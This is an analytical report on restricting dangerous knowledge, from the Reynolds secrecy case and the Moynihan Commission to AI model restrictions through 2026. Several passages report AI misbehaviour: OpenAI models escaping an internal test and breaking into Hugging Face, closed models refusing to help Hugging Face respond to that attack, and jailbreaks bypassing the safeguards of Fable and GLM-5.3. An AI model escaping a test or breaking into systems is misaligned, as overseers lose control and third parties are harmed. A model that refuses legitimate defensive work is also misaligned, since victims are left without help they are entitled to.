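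In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned that the Air Force had declassified its accident reports, and she ordered the one on the crash. The report mentioned secret electronic equipment but did not describe it. It blamed the crash on mistakes by the base commander, mechanics and crew, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based false record*. Because the Air Force had not followed its own technical orders, the plane was "not considered safe for flight", in words quoted by the encyclopedia article *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*.

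The families accused the government of deceiving the Court, but an appeals court disagreed. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, reasoned that the Air Force had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29 as well as for the equipment on board. The report did contain a few details that might have interested an enemy, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the mission's need for a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above.

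The Air Force clearly benefited from withholding a report that showed its own negligence. It is less clear that its officials lied. The families had to meet an extremely demanding standard of proof, so their defeat does not show that the officials were honest. But *Herring v. United States*, the Department of Justice's reply to the families, points out that military secrets filled only a few pages of the government's original brief to the Supreme Court. The government had mostly claimed a general power to withhold documents, and had argued openly that witnesses to accidents would be less frank if the reports became public. It had also offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members.

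This makes a plot to invent a military secret less likely. The refusal to show the trial judge the report is much harder to defend, because he could have withheld the sensitive details and given the widows the rest.

### Griswold and the Moynihan Commission

As the government's chief advocate in the Supreme Court, Erwin Griswold argued in 1971 that newspapers should be stopped from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1989, he wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He thought people who classify documents are mainly worried about "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". His opinion is more credible because he was conceding that his opponents had been right.

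However, publication tested only some of the government's fears. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the history, had withheld four volumes on secret peace negotiations, which Griswold had listed among the most dangerous parts. Griswold still accepted in 1989 that a government might need to keep secret the details of weapons or of negotiations in progress.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, examined the whole secrecy system and reported in 1997 that federal secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret" (quoted in Government Executive's *Panel*, 1997). About three million government and industry employees could mark material as classified, mostly by copying or interpreting earlier classification decisions.

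*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the commission's report, gives widely different estimates of how much of this secrecy was unnecessary. The office that oversaw classification thought that between 1 and 10 per cent of classified documents did not need to be classified. A former executive secretary of the National Security Council thought only 10 per cent of classification protected legitimate secrets. The low estimate deserves some suspicion because it came from people whose job was to keep the system in order. The commission doubted that anyone could measure the problem precisely.

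Much of the unnecessary secrecy seems to have come from habit. One intelligence agency classified a memorandum about a family day for employees because the person who signed it was under cover. Leaving out the name would have solved the problem. When the commission's staff asked officials why certain slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Often no one could trace who had classified a document, so people had little reason to think carefully before classifying one.

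The commission also found officials who used secrecy to gain power or avoid scrutiny. Its summary, *Secrecy* (1997), said that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It also cited wartime codebreaking and the diplomacy before President Nixon's visit to China as successful uses of secrecy. The commission recommended a law to govern classification. Nearly twenty years later, Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, told Congress that most of the commission's proposals had come to nothing.

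### Signs of self-interest, and when they mislead

Outsiders usually cannot read internal memoranda until decades later, but they can look for signs of self-interest in the restriction itself. Five signs are fairly easy to observe, though any of them can mislead: a scope wider than the stated harm, exemptions for the restrictors' allies, concealed reasons, no end date, and restrictors who do not follow the restriction themselves.

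Haywood's memorandum is a good example of an overly broad restriction, because it covered reports that the commission's own rules would have allowed it to release. But a broad rule may simply be easier to administer. Yandle notes that officials prefer simple rules because such rules leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. A fact that seems harmless can also be a clue to a secret, as the price of enriched uranium may have been.

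Exemptions look suspicious when they follow influence rather than risk, as the peers' protection from searches did. When Dan Kaminsky discovered a security flaw in 2008, he told the main software makers before the public. This favoured powerful companies, but they were the ones that could repair the flaw. It therefore helps to ask what exempted people will do with their access.

Officials protecting a real secret often have to conceal their reasons too. In the 1940s American codebreakers began reading Soviet intelligence messages in a project called Venona. Shapin writes that this evidence could have been central to the prosecution of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for spying, but that using it in court would have revealed the project. Anyone who concluded that the government had no better evidence would have been wrong. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the codebreaking, so the secret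 was worth less than officials thought, but their reason for keeping it was genuine. People who suspected a hidden weakness in the American encryption standard made a similar mistake.

A government can conceal a fact and still publish its rules for what to conceal. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that early classification guidelines let officials protect the government's "prestige", and some of the rules were secret. Hidden rules are a better sign of self-interest than hidden facts, because an enemy usually learns little from a rule against using secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

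The lack of an end date is weaker evidence that a restriction serves those who impose it when the secrets are technical than when they are military plans. Galison describes Defense Department guidance under which officials should keep most information secret for less than ten years or justify a longer period, whereas nuclear weapons data have no expiry date. A good centrifuge design could still help a country make bomb material decades later, but officials can review such secrets regularly. In 1945 the government's own Tolman Committee advised that disclosure would serve the country's interests in the long term, by which it meant years rather than decades.

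When people who impose a restriction ignore it themselves, they give outsiders a reason to doubt the danger. The Moynihan Commission noted that officials who condemned leaks sometimes leaked secrets themselves to win arguments within the government. But a government that keeps hydrogen bomb designs from its citizens while building the bombs is not necessarily being hypocritical, since its own restraint would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Self-restraint can also make a restriction seem more useful than it is. The physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940 gave up credit for important work, which is good evidence of their sincerity, but their silence probably did little to slow Germany.

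### The officials' defence

Officials often reply that outsiders lack the context to judge a secret. In the *Reynolds* litigation, Aldisert thought it almost impossible to know for certain which seemingly trivial details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. The trial court agreed, holding that the government of the time had understood the danger better than anyone can in hindsight. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who finds an old report harmless, since it may look that way because the equipment is obsolete and the enemy no longer exists.

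The objection is weaker when the reviewers have the context. The Moynihan Commission examined classified documents and questioned the people who produced them, and it still found secrets that protected nothing important. The radiation inquiry studied a secret 1950s programme that collected human tissue, including the bones of stillborn infants, to measure fallout from nuclear tests. The inquiry easily found documents that gave public relations as a reason for secrecy, but had more trouble finding any from the time that explained why national security required it. Surviving participants also struggled to reconstruct a national security reason.

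Officials can also often supply the missing context. The trial judge in *Reynolds* could have read the accident report in private and asked the Air Force to explain it. The National Research Council's experts on encryption received security clearances for much the same purpose. Such reviewers may still miss things because they depend on officials to show them the right documents. They also cannot fully explain their conclusions to the public.

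## Restrictions on AI models from 2019 to 2026

The first widely noticed attempt to hold back an AI model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. It therefore first released a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

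In August, before the nine months were over, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. They had no earlier experience with language models and trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI's warning proved a poor description of GPT-2, whose longer texts tended to wander off the subject, but a much better forecast, since spammers and propagandists have used later models for most of the misuses OpenAI listed. The delay did little to prepare anyone for those models. OpenAI published a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but because it was trained on GPT-2, it was of little use against later models. The restriction was still probably justified at the time, because it was short and had few drawbacks, and OpenAI reviewed it at each stage.

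In February 2023, Meta tried a looser form of control with its model LLaMA, letting researchers apply for the weights and run the model on their own computers. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly, and Meta had no way to get them back. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version. A timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases between LLaMA and August 2026. Chinese companies made all four of the 2026 releases.

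### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose owners keep the weights private. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any open-weight model had needed at the time.

The rule exempted all published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Exempting weaker closed models makes sense, because requiring a licence for them achieves nothing when foreigners can download a stronger model. Exempting published weights oddly meant that a company might need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them for the whole world. Philip Zimmermann's company had similarly been able to export PGP by printing it. Officials had judged that the benefits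 of open models outweighed the risks at that point, but the rule gave them no way to stop a dangerous release if they were wrong.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the rule's effectiveness was never tested. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

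### Claude Mythos Preview

The next major restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off the market (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Without human help, the model could find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws first.

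Anthropic gave them access through a programme described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also joined. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Like Dan Kaminsky in 2008, it went first to companies that could fix the flaws.

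By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The 10,000 figure counts flaws found rather than repaired, so it overstates how much safer the software had become. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them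 without safeguards.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and its launch had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measured how well a model builds exploits. It put the version of Mythos Preview that partners received about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had been comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

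The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for extensive searching. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools he already had.

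Anthropic's warning therefore had some basis, although the model stood out more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Anthropic's lead over other American companies was also brief. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests.

### The directive of 12 June

Mythos Preview also changed what the American government wanted. In early May, the administration called in the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and proposed compulsory checks before release, modelled on drug approval, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. In the executive order he signed on 2 June, President Trump asked only for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

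Anthropic released Mythos 5 a week later. The company also had Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

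The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the technique uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a clear and fair process.

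This is one party's account, and officials have not published the evidence outsiders would need to check it. But the order's scope was strange regardless of the evidence. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, and the order excluded foreign employees, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards.

Anthropic's position had also changed quickly. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Ten days later it defended a public model, Fable, by arguing that perfect protection was probably impossible and that Fable's safeguards were the best anyone had deployed. Both statements can be true, since the safeguards were supposed to keep Fable's users away from the most dangerous abilities, but together they help explain why an official might have worried.

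The government reversed the decision, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order. That day, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) described the episode as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. They thought it had shown foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight. They also reported that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

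On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that any business could download and run it regardless of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the directive. That may be true of its timing and marketing, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the directive. Chinese open models were also gaining users long before June. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, their share of traffic rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026.

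### How long the head start lasted

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the gap between open and closed models. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and also used simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

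CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, made its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later used Epoch AI's combined index to place Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The table compares the results of both.

| Open-weight model | Measured by | Closed model of similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases from January to September 2025 | AISI | Leading models at the time | 6 to 10 months |
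| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, long attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry, combined index | Leading models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

The gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, although the estimate for GLM-5.3 suggests that it may not shrink every time. AISI considers its results on long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and its simulated networks had no defenders. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try hard to get their best performance.

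Open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one Claude run, and so may not need the best model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable at hacking that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried it in a controlled setting. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Z.ai had copied the American companies' method of vetted access, but used it for two weeks instead of several months.

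GLM-5.3 came very close to Mythos Preview in one important test, building working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference could easily be chance. In September, Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, quoted in the same analysis, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

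If the exploit test is the right measure, Anthropic's head start lasted less than five months, from 7 April until about 28 August. That is a few weeks short of the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues had calculated as the best head start for Mythos Preview, but their figure is too rough for the difference to matter. By that measure, anyone could also download a model of this kind less than three months after Anthropic had forecast 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies rather than one, so it may still prove accurate, but a defender who relied on it to plan repairs would have been unprepared.

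Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. Barry's estimate puts it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.3 seems to match Mythos Preview at writing an exploit for a given flaw but fall behind when it has to plan a whole attack.

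Z.ai's own most impressive figure is less informative. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym test, beating both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch AI had already suspected in June that the best models were close to the test's highest meaningful score.

### Hugging Face's choice of model

In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's engineers asked leading closed models to help with the investigation, but the models refused because of their safeguards. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

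Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, attributes the refusals to security rules that could not distinguish an attacker from a victim. Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, overstates the model's role. Hugging Face used it to analyse the attack and support its response, which falls short of stopping the attack. But Axios also reports that the American models refused to help, which is a serious drawback of restriction. Filters have trouble separating attackers from victims because both need help with much the same work.

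Wider vetted access might have solved the problem, because Hugging Face is the sort of organisation a company could approve in advance. Such access would not help a small firm that nobody had considered approving before it was attacked.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that companies should offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring, and that American laboratories should publish more open ones. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. He also argues that attackers will avoid closed models whose users are monitored, and that they already have open models only a few months behind the closed ones.

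His argument for monitored access is stronger than his argument for open weights. If a company finds attackers misusing a closed model, it can ban them or improve the safeguards. AISI, which also values open models for privacy and research, points out that a developer permanently loses those options when it publishes the weights. Saxe's claim about numbers also depends on defenders acting quickly, and the backlog of repairs in Project Glasswing suggests many could not.

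Other critics thought governments should focus on security instead of restricting models. A column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies while drawing money away from securing systems. If open models do trail by only a few months, the Lawfare column is largely right that restrictions can't keep dangerous models from bad actors permanently, but it overlooks the value of a short delay.

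### Lambert's change of mind

In April, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that it was too soon to treat Mythos Preview as a reason to stop progress in open models. By 6 October, GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, with little sign that much had changed. Lambert wrote that day that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger. He thought people who feared open models had in effect made a prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

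Blanco likewise found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date. But a month is a short time to test such a prediction. Attackers seldom announce which model they used, and someone who finds a valuable flaw may wait before exploiting it.

Later that month, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began calling it "Black October". Then hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier post but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software.

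He was right to be less confident, but October's events are hard to interpret. One would expect more disclosed flaws if defenders were using AI to find and repair them, and also if attackers were about to find them. The Binance theft is weak evidence about open models. The FBI blamed North Korea, and the security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* in November that the only new element was the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance itself.

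Lambert also cites an experiment by Epoch AI, whose staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from what it stole, so the exploit does not cause serious harm by itself. But some of those steps are ordinary criminal work, and gangs that already send fake emails in bulk would not find them very hard.

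### Who gains from closed and open models

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has accused Anthropic of self-interest because Fable's limits also hindered customers who wanted to build rival AI models. Anthropic says its restrictions protect against misuse and that it is working as quickly as it can towards a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It also says that storing Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks has real costs for its business.

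That is a reasonable defence of the cybersecurity limits, which fit the danger Anthropic describes and which its customers disliked. It is a weaker answer to Ng, because commercial gain explains a limit on building competing products better than fear of hackers does. Anthropic could argue that a rival model built with Fable's help might reach the public without safeguards, as GLM-5.3 did, but then the limit should depend on how the competitor plans to release its model.

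Companies can also publish weights out of self-interest. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed his board to propose releasing a model people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In 2025 Altman said publicly that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (quoted in Willison, 2025). That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

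A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced hacking skills, three days after Z.ai announced one. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, which weakens his warning as evidence. Z.ai's praise for openness is also weaker evidence, because GLM's availability is one of its main selling points against American models. The AISI and CAISI measurements are more useful because neither body sells a model, although CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead.

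### The pause of November 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic was offering two versions of its best model. It released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, with safeguards, and kept Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations.

On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days.

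The pause on releases could matter more, because it keeps new abilities from most users while it lasts. It does not affect Fable 5.2, which is already on sale, or other companies' models, including GLM-5.3. Amodei tied the end of the pause to better filters rather than a date, and Anthropic itself will decide when they are good enough.

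## Criteria for restrictions, applied to the past cases and to AI

Whether Anthropic should be the only judge of when its pause ends depends on what makes a restriction good. The older cases suggest eight criteria, although each criterion fits at least one case badly.

| Criterion | A case that supports it | A case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is severe and hard to reverse | Nuclear weapons: nobody can undo a nuclear war | The Bible: a censor who believes in hell can say the same of any heresy |
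| The target is a specific recipe or object, not general understanding | Virology: a broad American order stopped work on tuberculosis | The hydrogen bomb: its central idea would fit on a napkin |
| A chokepoint exists | Enriched uranium and plutonium: a bomb design is useless without one of them | Printing presses, which let the Crown control harmless books too |
| The head start is long enough, and somebody uses it for defence | The internet flaw of 2008, which software makers repaired in secret | The American atomic monopoly: no defence was possible, but delay may still have helped |
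| The people kept out can protect themselves without it | Weak export encryption, which left ordinary users exposed | The bird flu papers, which some health officials needed and most readers did not |
| Independent people can review the reasons, and those refused can appeal | *Reynolds*, in which the judges ruled without reading the accident report | Venona, whose secrecy officials could not have explained in public |
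| It has an end date | GCHQ's silence about public-key cryptography, which outlasted its rediscovery by 21 years | Centrifuge designs, which stay useful for decades |
| The restrictor gains no monopoly | The Stationers, who searched for rivals' books as well as seditious ones | The atomic bomb, where prolonging a monopoly was the purpose |

Severity is the easiest criterion to abuse, because anyone can describe a catastrophe. People who propose a restriction should also have to say how likely the harm is and why. Even then, experts may disagree. Ron Fouchier's estimate of the likelihood differed from his critics' by a factor of more than three million.

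A chokepoint makes a restriction easier to enforce, whatever its purpose. Control of London's presses helped the Crown suppress sedition and helped a few booksellers keep their monopoly on Latin classics. An effective restriction therefore needs outside review and an end date more than an ineffective one does. The end date can be a day when officials must justify the restriction again, an arrangement that would suit restrictions on centrifuge designs.

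### Three published frameworks

The biosecurity expert Jonathan Tucker edited a book, published in 2012 after his death, on how governments should choose which new technologies to control. Michael Moodie describes the method in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. Tucker's team rated the risk of misuse by how accessible a technology was, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm could follow and how soon. They rated its "governability" by five other factors:

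- how mature it was
- how many scientific disciplines it combined
- whether it consisted mainly of hardware or of information
- how fast it was advancing
- how far it had spread between countries

They applied the method to 14 current technologies. Only one, a type of miniature device for making chemicals, ranked high on both risk and governability.

AI models would probably rank low on governability because their weights are information, the field is moving fast, and several countries have capable developers. The chips used to train them would rank higher. But Tucker's factors leave out who controls a technology, so it would get the same score under an honest regulator as under the Stationers' Company.

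Moodie also doubted that another equally expert group would have given the same ratings. Some categories were hard to apply as well. According to Sprinkle's review *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (2013), one of Tucker's contributors objected that DNA is both information and a physical thing.

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004 and usually called the Fink report, focuses more on procedure. It lists seven kinds of experiment that need review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. Local safety committees would examine proposals first and send the difficult ones to a national committee. Scientists and journals would decide for themselves what to publish.

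The Fink committee thought that if the government had to control research results, it should classify them formally. The committee opposed a looser category of "sensitive but unclassified" research because vague rules would deter scientists from working on defences. It considered this a greater danger than the occasional publication of a harmful result. The American policy of July 2026 uses a similar list, but its test of "significant" consequences is vague. The committee also warned that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted them.

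In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) questions whether withholding information can work at all for a tool with many uses. In 2019 Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane argues that there is "no sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones.

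His alternative, structured access, is much like vetted access. He adds that the developer must stop users from copying or modifying the model, since anyone with their own copy could remove the rules. His argument is a good reason to apply the criterion about specific recipes cautiously to AI, because nobody can reliably remove the ability to hack from a model that writes software, whereas a journal can cut a method from a paper.

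### Scoring the five historical cases

The answers changed over time in each case, so the table gives scores for one restriction from each: the Catholic rule on vernacular Bibles, the English Licensing Act, the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, the 40-bit limit on exported encryption, and the current American policy on dangerous pathogen research.

| Criterion | Bible, 1564 | Printing, 1662 | Nuclear secrecy, 1946 | Encryption exports, 1992 | Virology, 2026 |
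|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, irreversible harm | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Specific target | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Chokepoint | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Head start used for defence | No | No | No | Disputed | Too early |
| People kept out can do without it | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Review and appeal | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
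| End date | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No monopoly | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

For the Bible, the harm is disputed because the worst of it was supposed to happen after death. Historical evidence can test only the fear of disorder, and that evidence is mixed.

The chokepoint in the nuclear column is the enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs. Secrecy about bomb designs did little to protect these materials. A column for control of nuclear materials would also have a "Yes" for a specific target. The monopoly is disputed because supporters of secrecy thought the American monopoly benefited the world, while the Soviet Union disagreed. Officials also used this secrecy to avoid lawsuits.

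Most of the disagreement about encryption exists because the relevant evidence is still secret. Losing access to foreign messages may have led to deaths, or it may have done very little harm. American agencies certainly used the delay, but mainly to read other people's messages rather than to prepare for losing that ability. The export rules also hurt American software companies, so the arrangement was very different from the Stationers' bargain. But the government kept a privileged ability to read messages whose encryption its rules had weakened.

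Only the Licensing Act had an end date, so Parliament had to vote to renew it, and in 1695 the Commons refused. If the Act had been permanent, its opponents would have needed a majority in both houses to repeal it, and the Lords wanted to keep it.

The criteria are more useful for finding faults in a restriction than for measuring its results, so a restriction with a better score did not necessarily achieve more. Nuclear secrecy scores better in the table than the encryption controls, but it probably gained the United States only a year or two, while weak foreign encryption gave American intelligence decades of useful access.

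### Where AI resembles the older cases

AI resembles printing because it is easy to copy and people use it for almost everything. A government that licensed every AI model would supervise a large share of ordinary writing and business, much as the licensers supervised every book. But Mill's defence of opinion covers less of what AI does, because a book can only inform or persuade a reader, who then has to act, while a model can write a program that breaks into a computer and then run it.

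Open-weight models are the AI systems most like cryptography, because they cross borders as easily as PGP did. But unlike encryption, which mostly protects the person who uses it, a model can also be used to attack other people. And while one programmer wrote PGP, only a few companies can train a leading AI model, which gives governments a chokepoint they never had with encryption software.

That chokepoint is the main reason people compare AI with nuclear weapons, but chips are harder to control than uranium. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. Chip controls also matter much less once a company has published a trained model.

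Virology offers the best comparison for accidents. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the harm came from the developer's own research, as in a laboratory leak, rather than from misuse by an outsider. But unlike an escaped virus, which spreads by itself, a copied model does nothing until somebody runs it. Repairing a software flaw also takes much less time than developing a vaccine and vaccinating the public.

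Because AI has something in common with each case, people can support almost any policy by choosing the right comparison. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* compares three such technologies and concludes that no single approach would work for all of them. Nor would a single approach work for all the ways of restricting AI.

### Vetted access to a hosted model

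Other American companies have followed Anthropic in keeping their strongest models from the public. On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would give the full Astra model only to a limited group of testers. Google held back Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

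Vetted access does well on several criteria. The developer's own servers are the chokepoint, and the developer can withdraw access from someone who misuses the model or grant access that it wrongly refused. The head start can also help defenders, as Project Glasswing showed by finding thousands of flaws, though repairs lagged behind.

The main weakness is that people who need help can be left out, as Hugging Face was when it needed help with an attack. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests checking the user as well as the question. Most questions would not require a user check, but anyone asking about advanced virology would have to be affiliated with a recognised research institution. Developers would publish these requirements so that people could get credentials before they needed them.

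This would help with requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. It would also make it harder to split a dangerous question into several innocent ones. Wybitul accepts that users would lose some privacy and have unequal access. The check would exclude a capable researcher without an institution but admit an insider like Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

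Vetted access also lets a company choose which customers get a valuable product. Shevlane replies that publishing a model would not share this power democratically, because everyone could use the model but nobody would have a say in how others used it. He is right, but he proposes putting companies under public rules, and so far they have mostly made their own. Companies could publish their admission standards, let an outside body hear appeals and set a date for reviewing each restriction, all without making their models much easier to misuse.

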